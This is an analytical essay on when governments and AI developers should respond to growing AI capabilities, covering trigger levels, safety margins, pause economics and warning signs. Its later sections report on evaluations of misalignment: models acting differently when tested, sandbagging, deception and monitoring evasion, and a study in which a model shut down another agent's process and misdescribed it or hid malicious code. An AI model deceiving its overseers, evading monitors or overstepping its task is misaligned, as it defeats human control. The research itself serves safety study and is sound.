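Halting a job does not recall copies of a model that other people hold, stop a rival from training a similar model, or fix a flaw in how the model behaves, which may require new research. An agreement among governments could easily take two years. With the faster doubling time, governments would have to start when models could do 12-minute tasks, a level models reached before the end of 2024.

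Several delays come before anyone makes a decision. METR needs at least one to two weeks to test a model and does not test every important one. If independent evaluators find a problem, the EU's Code of Practice lets the developer hold back publication for up to 30 business days, or longer in exceptional cases. Rules take even longer to change. The experts who led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter suggested reviewing it about every two years, with emergency updates in rare cases. An ability that doubles every four months would grow 64-fold in the two years between reviews.

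Actors can respond faster by agreeing in advance what they will do after each test result. In the example, removing the 3 months of deliberation would raise the trigger in the slower case from 100 hours to 168. A government could also prepare the legal powers and technical controls it would need, so that acting took less than 6 months.

A developer could instead freeze its model's abilities as soon as a warning appears and deliberate afterwards. The model would then improve only during the 3 months between tests, so its trigger could be 476 hours. A freeze is expensive if the warning is false, and it doesn't stop anyone else's model from improving.

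### If growth slows or defenses improve

Exponential growth cannot continue forever, and the growth in AI ability depends on inputs that may run short. Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that much of Anthropic's recent acceleration appears to come from faster growth in spending and other inputs. If so, a fall in investment could slow progress. METR has seen no sign of a slowdown in its data, but growth that will eventually level off looks exponential at first, so no one can tell from the trend where a limit might be.

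The two possible mistakes about growth have very different results. Suppose actors assume a doubling time of 4 months and set the trigger at 100 hours:

- If the true figure is 12 months, models need four years to get from 100 hours to 1,600. The actors needed only two years of lead time, so they have acted two years too early.
- If the true figure is 2 months, models need only eight months. The response takes 12, so it is four months too late even if the tests were perfectly accurate.

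The growth rate may also change during the response. If ability doubles every 4 months for the first half of the year and every 2 months for the second, the trigger should be 35 hours. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi notes that small changes in acceleration can greatly change when events happen. He considers it realistic, though unlikely, that humanity will pass the point of no return in 2027, and objects equally to plans that need longer than that and to plans that fail if nothing decisive happens by then. A trigger tied to measured ability works better in either case than one tied to a date, as long as people update D as new results come in.

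Better defenses could help by moving the line. If hospitals and power companies repair their software faster, for example, it takes a more capable model to cause a catastrophe. Suppose defenses improve so that the line doubles every M months. The trigger becomes

trigger level = line today / (k × 2^(L/D − L/M))

With D at 4 months and M at 12, the trigger in the example rises from 100 hours to 200. If defenses improved as fast as AI, the trigger would be 800 hours regardless of response time. Improving defenses is probably the best reply to the timing argument, because it can gain time without slowing AI down, and AI itself can do some of the defensive work.

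But the line can also fall if societies come to depend on AI systems they cannot switch off, or if the institutions that would respond grow weaker. Planners who count on better defenses should therefore use improvements already made and tested. If they include improvements they only hope for, they should use a larger k in the formula to reflect the uncertainty.

### Creeping up to an announced line

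Publishing a trigger gives people a reason to stay just below it. A developer whose extra duties begin at 100 hours may prefer to release a model that scores 95. In the study of deterrence, "salami tactics" are a series of steps that are each too small to be worth a confrontation but together defeat a prohibition. Thomas Schelling's example, in *Arms and Influence* (1966), is a child told to stay out of the water. The child dips its feet in from the bank, then stands in the shallows, then wades, and no step seems worth a fight to the parents until the child is swimming away.

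If a trigger is in the right place, the harm comes from using up the margin beyond it, not from approaching it. Suppose a regulator lets developers exceed the 100-hour trigger by 20% because a product launch is close, and then makes that the new limit. With a doubling time of 4 months, this uses up about one month of the 16-month lead. Five such concessions in a row, each seemingly unimportant at the time, raise the trigger to 249 hours and use up more than five months.

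Creeping can also happen while the number stays the same. A developer can test its model with weak tools and get a lower score, or divide a long project among many agents. METR counts a thousand separate one-hour problems as one-hour work, not as a thousand-hour task. This is sensible for measuring a single agent but could miss what a large team of agents can do.

A rule can even weaken without anyone changing it. Under the EU Code, developers need not apply its security measures to a model that is less capable than one anyone can download. The exemption makes sense for each model, since a thief would gain little by stealing it. But each time a more powerful model is openly released, more models become exempt, without any regulator deciding that their abilities are safe to leave unguarded.

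Keeping the exact trigger secret would make it harder for developers to move right up to it, but they could not plan for it and outsiders could not check that anyone enforced it. It seems better to publish the trigger and give developers duties that begin before they reach it. For instance, a developer might have to report each large rise in a model's score and justify the next round of training before starting it.

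### Setting the line from an acceptable risk

Nothing in the formula justifies putting the line at 1,600 hours rather than 400 or 6,400. In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) proposed a way to choose such a line. At the time, some companies had set thresholds for their models' abilities, but apparently none had set clear limits on the severity or likelihood of harm they would accept. It was therefore unclear whether the thresholds kept the risk acceptable.

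They recommended that a company or, preferably, a regulator first decide what probability and severity of harm would be too much. Analysts would then build a risk model, which traces the steps from an AI system's abilities to the harm, and use it to set the capability threshold at the level of ability where the risk would exceed that limit. The model would also help them choose safeguards to keep the risk below the limit.

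Suppose, using invented figures, that a regulator accepts at most a 1 in 1,000 chance per year of a certain kind of attack succeeding, and expects one serious attempt every ten years. Each attempt can then have at most a 1% chance of success. If the risk model indicates that AI help raises the chance to 1% once AI models can do 1,600-hour tasks, the regulator sets the line at that capability. If attempts became ten times as common, each could have at most a 0.1% chance of success, and the regulator would have to lower the line even though the AI models had not changed.

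For comparison, Koessler and colleagues cite US aviation, where the probability of a failure that would prevent safe flight and landing should not exceed 1 in a billion per flight hour. Britain's nuclear regulator considers a risk of death to a member of the public unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million.

Deciding on the acceptable risk in advance gives some protection against creeping, because it makes it harder for a company with an impressive model to decide that the risk is worth taking after all. But a risk limit also gives the company an incentive to estimate the risk as low, and estimates for AI are so unreliable that outsiders would have trouble proving them wrong. Koessler and colleagues therefore wanted companies to base their decisions mainly on capability thresholds, and risk thresholds to inform the choice of those thresholds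 without determining it.

Later work, including the 2026 study by Jackson and colleagues, has not removed the difficulty. In the example, if the estimated chance of success could be wrong by a factor of ten, the 1,600-hour line might be far too high. Allowing for this error would require a separate margin, because k covers only errors in measuring the model.

### The safety margin in the EU Code

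The EU Code of Practice makes a safety margin part of the decision to go ahead with a model. According to the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, developers who sign it must define risk tiers in terms of what models can do, though they may add risk estimates. The tiers must be measurable, and at least one must be higher than the model has reached. The developer then judges whether the risk is acceptable, "incorporating a safety margin" that allows for three kinds of uncertainty:

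- The sources of risk may change, for example if the model's abilities improve after the assessment. The growth term 2^(L/D) covers much of this.
- The assessment may be wrong, for example because testers failed to bring out everything the model can do. This corresponds to k.
- The safeguards may fail, because people or the model itself circumvent them or switch them off.

The formula has no term for the last of these. If a developer considers a higher level of ability acceptable because of a safeguard, the developer should also work out where the line would be without that safeguard.

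The Code also requires action before a risk becomes unacceptable. A signatory may go ahead only if the risk is acceptable, and must take measures if it can reasonably foresee that the risk will soon become unacceptable. These can include restricting, withdrawing or recalling a model, followed by a new assessment. To make foresight possible, developers must estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of their models has reached. They may give a range of dates or a probability distribution, but must explain their assumptions. Before putting a model on the market, they must also report to the EU's AI Office how large their margins are and what conditions would invalidate their case for going ahead.

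These provisions follow the timing argument closely, but they don't set the most important number, the size of the margin. The margin has to be "appropriate", and the Code gives no minimum or method of calculation. One developer could allow for three months of growth and another for a year. With a doubling time of 4 months, those are factors of 1.7 and 8. The AI Office could compare these margins more easily if developers had to state L, D and k separately.

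The margin also covers only what a single developer can foresee about its own models. It does not require the developer to allow for the time governments would need to respond or rivals would need to stop. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, points out that the Code, which the Commission published in July 2025, is a voluntary way to comply with the EU's AI Act. When METR (2025) published a sample safety policy drawn mainly from the Code, it said it did not believe the sample would reduce risks to acceptable levels.

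## The cost of stopping too soon

Acting early leaves time to respond, but people will sometimes stop a system that was harmless. Whether stopping a system early is worthwhile depends on what people give up and what they learn while it is stopped.

### The value of keeping a choice open

In two 1974 papers, economists explained why an irreversible choice needs a stronger case than a reversible one. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher wrote about developing wild land, and Claude Henry wrote about irreversible investments. People who leave a valley wild this year can still dam it next year, when they know more about what it is worth, but if they dam it now, they can't use what they learn later to decide. Economists use the term "option value" for the benefit of being able to act on later information. This benefit exists even for a planner who doesn't mind risk, so a planner who compares only the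 average outcomes expected today will build too often.

Suppose an AI system has a 1% chance of being unsafe, and that releasing it gains 10 if it is safe and loses 500 if it is not.

- Releasing it now is worth 0.99 × 10 − 0.01 × 500, or 4.9.
- If waiting costs 3 and reveals the truth, developers release the system only when it is safe, and waiting is worth 0.99 × 10 − 3, or 6.9.
- If waiting reveals the truth but costs 6, it is worth 3.9.
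- If waiting costs 3 but catches only half the bad cases, it is worth 0.99 × 10 − 0.005 × 500 − 3, or 4.4.

Waiting is better than immediate release at the lower cost with full information, but worse in the last two cases. It is worthwhile only if its cost is low and it is informative. In this example, waiting must cost less than 5 if it catches every bad case, and less than 2.5 if it catches half. False alarms lower the limit further because each one may forfeit a gain of 10, and they can outnumber real alarms when danger is rare.

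The case for waiting also depends on the loss being permanent. If developers could withdraw a bad system and repair the harm for 20, releasing it at once would be worth 9.9 − 0.2, or 9.7, and there would be no reason to wait.

### Economic models of AI adoption

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, apply this reasoning to an economy in which each industry can switch from an old technology to AI. AI makes output grow faster, but it may turn out to have many harmful uses, which they call a disaster. If a disaster comes, some of the industries that have adopted AI cannot switch back. A planner should let an industry adopt AI once the extra output per year exceeds

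μ × λ × η × (the long-run loss if the industry is stuck with AI)

Here μ is the current probability that AI would eventually cause a disaster, λ is the yearly rate at which the disaster would arrive in that case, and η is the chance that the industry could not switch back.

Each year without a disaster makes a future one less likely, so μ falls and more industries can adopt AI. In a numerical example, μ starts at 20%, λ is 5% and η is one half. After 20 years without a disaster, μ falls to about 8%. If AI adds 0.6 percentage points to annual growth, only about 3% of industries should be using it by then, and full adoption takes about 40 years. If AI adds 1.8 points, full adoption takes almost 60 years.

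In this model, a better technology should spread more slowly. More capable AI does more damage when it goes wrong, and faster growth puts more of the benefit in the distant future, so a short delay sacrifices relatively little. The result reverses for industries where the harm would be smaller than the benefit. Companies left to themselves adopt too quickly because part of the damage falls on other people.

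Several of the model's assumptions favor waiting. The planner learns about the danger as time passes, whether or not anyone uses AI. AI keeps improving at the same rate even when nobody uses it, and it does harm only through use. The model therefore supports slow deployment much more than a halt in development. It cannot represent a system that escapes from its developer before release.

In *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, Gans (2024) instead assumes that if AI is harmful, the chance of discovering this in the first of two periods equals the share of the economy that has adopted it. Suppose, with invented figures, that AI brings a benefit of 1 per period, but has a 35% chance of being harmful, in which case it also does damage of 3 per period. Adopting it everywhere then produces an average net loss of 0.05 in the first period.

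- If people can drop AI later, they should adopt it everywhere. They lose 0.05 at first but learn the truth, and in the 65% of cases where AI is harmless they gain 1 in the second period. The total is 0.60.
- If they cannot drop it, adopting it everywhere loses 0.10 over the two periods. Adopting it in a little under half the economy gains 0.10, because that much use reveals many of the bad cases while the rest of the economy can still stay out.
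- If laboratory tests would find half of the harmful cases, people could adopt nothing in the first period and go ahead in the second only if the tests found no harm. That would gain 0.30.

The table gives Gans's general results on how the chance to learn should affect adoption in the first period. Here, an optimist would adopt AI on present evidence and a pessimist would not.

| How people learn about harm | If they can reverse adoption | If they cannot |
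|---|---|---|
| By using AI | Adopt faster | Optimists slow down, pessimists may try some |
| In the laboratory | No change | Optimists slow down, pessimists do not change |

For many ordinary harms, Gans's assumption is more realistic. No laboratory test would have shown how a social media algorithm changes the behavior of millions of people. But people can learn about a harm through use only if they can survive it and detect it while they can still respond. The harms Gans mainly has in mind, such as job losses and misinformation, usually meet both conditions, but a loss of control might meet neither.

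Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, allow for both kinds of learning. In their model, a company scales up a technology that nobody can scale back, and the regulator knows less than the company about the danger. They prove that a speed limit gives the best guarantee against the worst case. The limit caps how far the company may scale up in each period and changes as evidence arrives, which preserves the option of stopping later. The proof does not establish how high the cap should be for AI.

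They also discuss the 2023 open letter that asked laboratories to pause training of systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for at least six months. They think it looks premature in hindsight, because stronger systems have not caused significant harm and people have learned a great deal from building them. That is fair evidence about the systems that came next, but hindsight is a poor test of whether a precaution was justified. In the two-period example, waiting at a cost of 3 is the right choice even though it turns out to be unnecessary 99 times in 100.

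### The price of a pause

*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) quantifies the downsides of a pause for an AI company that divides its computing power among customers, safety research and making its models more capable. The main figures come from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. At full speed, AI would go from automating software engineering to surpassing top human experts at almost everything in 18 months, with a 75% chance of an irreversible loss of control during that time. A rival would need about a year to catch up, so the company has room for a 12-month delay.

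Gan then caps the risk of catastrophe at about 5% a month across three companies. Without any safety research, the final model would exceed the cap about 57-fold, so the research has to halve the danger almost six times. If safety research is as productive as Gan assumes and gets all the computing power, each halving takes 2.9 months, and the whole task takes at least 17 of the 30 months available. If the research is less than 57% as productive as Gan assumes, no schedule can keep the danger below the cap without a delay of more than a year.

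One policy that can do both is to spend a year on safety research alone and then follow the original development schedule a year late. Computing power quadruples during the pause, so development afterwards needs an eighth of the total instead of half, and the rest can go to further safety work. In the least favorable case where the policy still keeps to the cap, the chance of catastrophe is 8%. Customers lose 13% of the value they would have received over five years, including all of it in the first two years. If research is as productive as Gan assumes, a pause of 7.5 months is enough, and customers lose 4.1%.

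These figures follow from one group's judgments, and other forecasters put the danger far lower. The model also assumes that the company obeys the rule and that the rival sets a fixed deadline. Its most useful result is that the same pause can be well worth making or nearly worthless, depending on how much protection a month of safety research provides, which nobody has measured.

The best time to pause is also uncertain. Safety research may become more productive with stronger models to study, which is a reason not to stop too soon. But the models in use remain dangerous in the meantime, and a later pause cannot undo a catastrophe that happens before it.

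### When stopping is irreversible too

In the two-period example, people who wait can always go ahead later on the same terms. Opponents of early action can object that this is often false. Patients die while a cure is delayed. A country that stops may lose its lead for good. And if a government uses up its political support on a halt that proves unnecessary, it may not have enough for another halt when the danger is real.

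*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, which supports a halt, concedes that its plan would forgo useful AI, give up the US lead, impose costs on industry and financial markets, and create some openings for authoritarian rule. It estimates that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in only about six months.

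The example can also include the risk of losing a lead. Suppose there is a chance r that a rival releases the same system, unchecked, while the cautious country waits. That country then misses the gain and still faces the 1% chance of losing 500. Waiting is now worth 6.9 − 14.9r, which is more than the 4.9 from an immediate release only if r is below about 13%. The risk of losing a lead is therefore a strong argument against stopping alone for long, but a much weaker one against a joint halt, which would make r smaller if countries could verify it.

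The other losses are real, but they are less permanent than the catastrophe. If a cure arrives five years late, it can't help the people who died in those years, but everyone after them still benefits. Human extinction would leave no one to benefit. Political support can also return, though perhaps not in time. These losses therefore add to the harm of stopping too soon, sometimes by a lot, but they don't make it as bad as stopping too late.

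Governments can also prepare to stop AI development without stopping it yet. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) propose an "Off Switch": the technical, legal and institutional means to halt dangerous AI work on demand. They expect that the world will eventually need to use it, but argue that even people who doubt this should want humanity to be able to stop if it decides to. Building an off switch would preserve that option while giving up little, since AI development continues until somebody uses it. But governments would have to monitor computing power, and they could abuse that authority.

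### What AI researchers think of red lines

Twenty of the 25 researchers interviewed for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Field, Douglas and Krueger invited 182 people and held the interviews in August and September 2025. Seven participants worked at leading AI companies, four had left such companies, nine were at universities, and the other five worked elsewhere in industry or at nonprofits.

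Participants were split, however, on whether red lines were a good idea. The interviewers defined these as limits that, if crossed, should trigger a big response from developers or governments. Almost all participants favored more transparency, for example through mandatory reporting. Supporters and opponents of red lines raised the same three difficulties.

It is hard to specify a red line that is both easy to check and closely tied to the risk. A forecasting researcher said, "The more concrete your red line, the more decoupled it becomes" from the risk itself. A ban on "autonomous self-improvement" targets the danger directly, but it is as hard to apply consistently as one on "meaningful uplift". A ban on models that exceed a certain score on a coding test is easy to check, but a model could exceed the score without being able to improve itself, or learn to improve itself without reaching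 the score. Such errors do less harm if exceeding the score triggers only a closer investigation, as at a warning line, rather than a halt.

Participants also doubted that anyone could verify and enforce a red line. AI companies already use software to improve their software, so it is hard to say where forbidden self-improvement begins, and some thought policing it would take unjustifiable surveillance.

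The last difficulty was timing. One former company researcher feared that lines would hold back useful work if set too early and be useless if set too late. Another participant, who works at a leading company, expected any threshold fixed in advance to look "pretty silly" in hindsight.

The sample was small and not random, and the interviews took place before AI agents broke into Hugging Face in 2026. Field and colleagues conclude that researchers are skeptical of red lines and prefer transparency, but only five participants clearly expressed that preference. Transparency also doesn't really replace red lines. Reports can show a government how close a model is to a dangerous ability, but the government still has to decide what to do about it.

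### Halting early, acting on thresholds, or building resilience

Nobody knows how capable AI systems would have to be to escape human control. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit, want to halt AI development well short of any level that might be dangerous. Holden Karnofsky has proposed acting when models meet thresholds set in advance. He helped develop the first such company safety policies and later joined Anthropic. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor would rely mainly on making society more resilient.

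Even people who agree on the odds can disagree about these positions. In the two-period example, suppose that a test flags 80% of dangerous systems and 10% of harmless ones. Developers who follow thresholds wait only after an alarm, and waiting costs 3. Suppose also that resilience would cut the loss by 80%, before counting the cost of building it.

| Policy | Value if the loss is 500 | Value if the loss is 5,000 |
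|---|---|---|
| Release at once | 4.9 | −40.1 |
| Always wait | 6.9 | 6.9 |
| Wait only after an alarm | 8.6 | −0.4 |
| Release at once, with better defenses | 8.9 | −0.1 |

With the smaller loss, waiting every time gives up value unnecessarily. With the larger loss, waiting every time is the only policy with a positive value, because tests and defenses that fail one time in five are no longer good enough. People who think the worst outcome is human extinction will tend to use the last column.

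MIRI's researchers argue in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that no reliable method can predict when AI will become dangerous, so the limit should be conservative. Their draft would ban new training runs that use more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, and would require approval and monitoring for those between 10²² and 10²⁴. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴, so the ban would cover runs as large as some that developers have already completed. People could keep using existing models.

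They give two reasons for not waiting until the danger is clearer. First, once somebody has trained a dangerous model, governments have to control every use of it as well as the training of new ones, which requires much more intrusive monitoring. Second, delay makes training harder to police, because better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given level of ability to about a third each year. After five years at that rate, a developer would need less than half a percent of the original computation, so governments would have to watch far smaller groups of chips. The draft therefore also restricts some research.

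The halt could last for decades, which would require far more sacrifice than the easy wait in the example. The paper accepts that a pause of about five years might reduce the risk substantially, but it recommends preparing for a longer one because nobody knows how hard it is to make superintelligence safe. Its case depends heavily on the chance of extinction, which it says many experts put at around 10%. A reader who puts it at one in 100,000 would have little reason to accept that sacrifice.

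Safety researchers must also be able to learn during a long halt, and they may learn less if they cannot study stronger models. MIRI's researchers reply that counting on advanced AI to solve its own safety problem would be reckless, because early systems might be too weak to solve it and stronger ones might already be uncontrollable.

Karnofsky's if-then commitments are meant to avoid a halt until there is evidence of danger. *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (Carnegie Endowment, 2024) presents them as a way to prepare for catastrophic risks without slowing new technology unnecessarily. People who disagree about how soon a dangerous ability will appear can still agree on what developers must do when it does. Karnofsky's companion paper, *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (2024), suggests six abilities that could serve as triggers.

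The commitments can do some good before any model meets a threshold. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), Karnofsky explains that one aim of the commitments was to make companies work urgently on protections. A company that has said a certain model would be unsafe without particular safeguards has a reason to prepare them, if only to avoid embarrassment.

This position depends on how often the tests miss dangerous systems. In the example with a loss of 500, waiting only after an alarm is better than always waiting as long as the test misses no more than about half of them. With a loss of 5,000, it can miss only about one in 20, so MIRI's doubts about prediction matter much more.

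People may also fail to act when a model meets the condition. The forum post *Retroactive If-Then Commitments* imagines thresholds somebody might have written in 2020, such as AI showing what looks like deceptive behavior. It argues that models have now met or nearly met all of them, so companies should pause. The researcher who expected old thresholds to look silly would instead conclude that people in 2020 would have put them in the wrong place. The post's example is so vague that a weak, harmless model could meet it, which makes it poor evidence that companies have passed a real danger point. But it does show how easily people can reinterpret a loosely worded condition once a model meets it.

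According to Zvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky now considers the strategy of specific commitments by companies a mistake and prefers aspirational goals. In the comments on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky wrote that he had always expected if-then commitments to work through government policy and had generally discussed escape clauses. That expectation makes his position more coherent, since a rule for every developer removes the fear of losing to a less careful rival. It also means voluntary thresholds are only a first step.

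In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to transform the economy over decades, as electricity did, because organizations are slow to change how they work. Society would then have time to adapt, and many defenses would not depend on the AI model. Hospitals, for example, can repair vulnerable software whichever model an attacker uses. Such a policy does not require anyone to locate the point of no return. It also avoids a danger they see in strict controls, which could concentrate AI in a few hands and leave society more fragile if the controls failed.

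Economic research partly supports this. Gans treats investments that limit harm as a form of insurance and finds that the more of them a planner makes, the less the planner needs to learn in advance. In the two-period example, waiting is not worthwhile once defenses cut a loss from 500 to 100, because it would cost 3 and prevent an expected loss of only 1.

MIRI's researchers answer that some attacks, possibly including biological ones, take far fewer resources than any defense against them. Even where defenders would eventually win, attackers may get the new tools first. The argument for resilience is most convincing for harms that must pass through systems people can strengthen, such as hospital software or the supply of synthetic DNA. It is less convincing for a loss of control that begins inside an AI company. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were still under evaluation, so slow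 adoption by the rest of the economy gave no protection.

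## Whether warning signs will come before the line

Karnofsky's if-then commitments work only if a system shows signs of danger before it reaches the line. A halt today would not depend on that, and neither would general resilience. People often assume that the signs will come first, but this is an empirical claim and it could be false. It needs four things to be true:

- Ability grows slowly enough between one test and the next that a system cannot pass from below the warning line to the red line, or close to it, in a single step.
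- Tests show what a system can really do.
- Testers measure something that leads to the harm.
- The people who could act see the results.

If each of these four conditions independently had a 90% chance of holding, there would be only a 66% chance that all four held. A single failure could let a system reach the red line without warning.

### Sudden and gradual gains

In the earlier example, the trigger is at 100 hours, the line is at 1,600 hours and ability doubles every 4 months. With a test every 3 months, ability grows about 1.7-fold between tests, so a model just below the trigger at one test will be far short of the line at the next. However, a sudden jump across only part of the gap could still leave too little time to respond. If one training run raised ability from 95 hours to 760, testers would see that it had passed the trigger, but the response takes 12 months and only about 4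 would remain before the line, instead of 16.

Most published measurements show fast growth without enormous leaps. Bengio, Clare and Prunkl (2025) explained in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* why they had to update their safety survey between annual editions. In less than a year, the best score on a set of very hard questions from over 100 fields had risen from about 5% to 25%, and the best score on research-level mathematics from about 10% to 25%. An annual test would have recorded each rise as one large step. The gains came largely without bigger training runs, so a regulator who watched only the amount of computation would have had little warning.

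Whether progress looks sudden depends partly on which models people can see. Zvi concedes that someone looking only at Anthropic's public models could reasonably see a steady trend with one jump at Claude Mythos, announced in April 2026. When the unreleased models are included, the data fit a general acceleration better than a single jump. This is mildly reassuring about the people inside the company, who saw the intermediate steps, but outsiders still saw something close to a jump.

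Gradual gains can also produce a sudden change in what a system can do. Suppose an attack requires a model to complete 20 steps, and the model has the same independent chance of completing each one.

| Chance of completing each step | Chance of completing all 20 |
|---|---|
| 80% | 1% |
| 90% | 12% |
| 95% | 36% |
| 99% | 82% |

Testers would see the danger coming much earlier by scoring each step of an attack than by recording only finished attacks, which would show almost nothing and then a rapid rise. That rise would still be real, because an attacker cares about finished attacks.

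Readers of *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*, a 2017 essay by MIRI founder Eliezer Yudkowsky, debated a broader version of this question. One objected that the AI successes of the time were all narrow and had taken years of effort, which gave no reason to expect a sudden general advance. Another replied that human brains did not evolve to do biochemistry or nuclear engineering, yet people can do both, which suggests that one general ability can unlock many others at once. A third imagined an AI system that needs three traits to match people. By the time developers add the last trait, they will probably have pushed the first two far beyond the human level, so the complete system will be superhuman in most respects from the start. On this view, gradual progress on each trait would still lead to a sudden jump in overall ability. Testers could get a warning only if they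 knew which trait was missing.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists among its limitations that relevant abilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Zvi is not convinced that the company's biological tests will catch a step change in advance. Graders estimated that the work of teams using Mythos 5.2 would take 15 working days to reproduce without the model, up from 8.4 for Claude Opus 5.5, but no team's report had ever scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Zvi agrees that Mythos 5.2 has not crossed the next threshold, but complains that nobody has said what score would have crossed it.

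Current evidence favors fast but fairly continuous growth in general ability. The evidence that any particular dangerous ability will grow this way is much weaker, because a single missing step may be all that holds a system back.

### What a reassuring test is worth

Anthropic accepts that models may behave differently when they recognize a test, as Kumari reports in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*. A good test result should therefore be less reassuring the more likely a dangerous system would be to get the same result.

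Anthropic's August 2026 report rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models in high-stakes settings as low, up from very low in February. METR reviewed that rating in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk was probably low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They put less weight on Anthropic's safeguards or on its success in training the models to behave well. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version also made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

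The review was fairly lightweight and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report, so it is not an independent test of the models. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it removed nothing, and METR did not change its conclusions.

Suppose, with invented figures, that there is a 10% chance that the true risk is high, and that an assessment gives a low-risk result in 95% of cases where the risk is low. If it also gives that result in 60% of cases where the risk is high, a low-risk result reduces the chance of high risk only to about 7%. If it gives that result in just 10% of high-risk cases, the chance falls to about 1%. METR complains that nobody knows which kind of assessment Anthropic has.

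A finding that models are safe because they are too weak to do much harm also has to be checked again for each stronger model, and at some point it will be false. If the methods cannot detect the higher risk, the assessment might still be "low" at that point.

Sometimes a test gives no usable result. According to *The perilous state of frontier AI*, METR tried and failed in June 2026 to measure how long a software task OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol could complete on its own. Under a rule that requires action only when a score exceeds a threshold, a missing score has the same effect as a safe one. A better rule would require the developer to act as if the model had crossed the threshold until somebody can measure it.

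Monitoring can also fail because it isn't running. Anthropic uses automatic filters to stop its models from helping anyone build a biological weapon. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that these filters did not run on contractors' conversations from May 2025 until April 2026. During those eleven months, the lack of alarms from those conversations was not evidence that nothing was wrong.

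### Measuring the wrong thing

One natural warning line for AI-run AI research is the point where AI systems can replace human researchers entirely. A test for that point can be accurate and still miss an earlier danger. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), which examined Anthropic's February risk report, objected that the company's argument overlooked how much AI could speed up research before automating all of it. That speedup can use up much of people's lead time while the test correctly shows that no system has passed.

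The objection looks stronger after METR's November finding that the pace of progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled. However, Chan and Huamani note in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid CEO's call to slowdown* that METR cautioned the speedup may be confined to well-specified tasks. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR considers it plausible that the company's July models had already crossed their early-warning threshold, though it agrees that the risk of catastrophe from them was low.

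Simpler measures have the same weakness. If testers judge safety by how often a model refuses questions about suicide, a model that refuses them all gets a perfect score, even though it leaves a person in crisis without help. Anthropic used this example in advice to other developers in November 2026, as Ryan reports in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*. The company also warned against testing with single questions, because people extract harmful information gradually, and a model that handles the first message well may fail by the fifth.

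### The behavioral indicators of Huang and colleagues

Nobody can check a test for loss of control against real cases, because once a clear case occurred, it might be too late to use the result. In *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tried to get around this by using simulations to study whether quick tests of separate behaviors could predict which models would misbehave in longer, more realistic tasks.

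They divide the danger into three factors, which they break down into 13 aspects:

| Factor | Aspects |
|---|---|
| Misaligned motive | Curiosity beyond the assigned task, self-preservation, power-seeking, bias in favor of AI, sycophancy |
| Harm-enabling capability | Autonomy, cyber capability, capabilities relevant to chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear harm |
| Monitoring evasion | Situational awareness, sandbagging, deception, persuasion, sabotage |

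The team scored each model on these aspects with 29 tasks, mostly from existing benchmarks, then multiplied the three factor scores together. Multiplying reflects the idea that all three factors must be present. A model that scored 0.6 for motive, 0.6 for capability and 0.1 for evasion would get 0.036, while one that scored 0.4 on all three would get 0.064, despite its lower average. Multiplying also carries an error in any one factor into the overall score, so if a model hid half its capability, its overall score would fall by half.

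For the longer tasks, the team wrote 20 scenarios in four areas: AI systems changing themselves without authorization, attacking other AI systems, pursuing hidden aims, and cooperating to get around restrictions. Each scenario had 20 versions, for a total of 400 cases. A model failed a case only if it completed the harmful task and the monitor, OpenAI's older GPT-4.1, did not catch it when reading the record afterwards. In one case, Google's Gemini 3 Pro was short of memory, so it shut down another AI agent's process to free some and described this as clearing away helper programs.

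Across 13 models, the correlation between the overall score and the average failure rate was 0.84, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship. For individual models in individual scenarios, the correlation fell to 0.57. Squaring these figures shows that the scores account for about 71% of the variation in the first case and 32% in the second. The scores are therefore much better for identifying a risky model than for predicting which scenarios it will fail in.

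Capability alone did not explain the results. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro had similar capabilities, but Gemini failed more often, which the team attributes to monitoring evasion. In Alibaba's Qwen models, step-by-step reasoning increased both capability and misaligned motives. Extra training and monitoring aimed at a model's specific weaknesses reduced its failures. Identifying those weaknesses is therefore more useful to a developer than a single capability score, because it shows what to fix.

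The correlation of 0.84 is based on only thirteen models. Its 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.54 to 0.95 if the models were independent, but they are not fully independent because five come from the Qwen family. The instructions in the scenarios also pushed models toward misbehavior. In one scenario, the instructions were to hide a copy of some malicious code before deleting the original, and the model did so. This shows that a model will go along with a harmful plan and conceal it, but not that it would form the plan itself.

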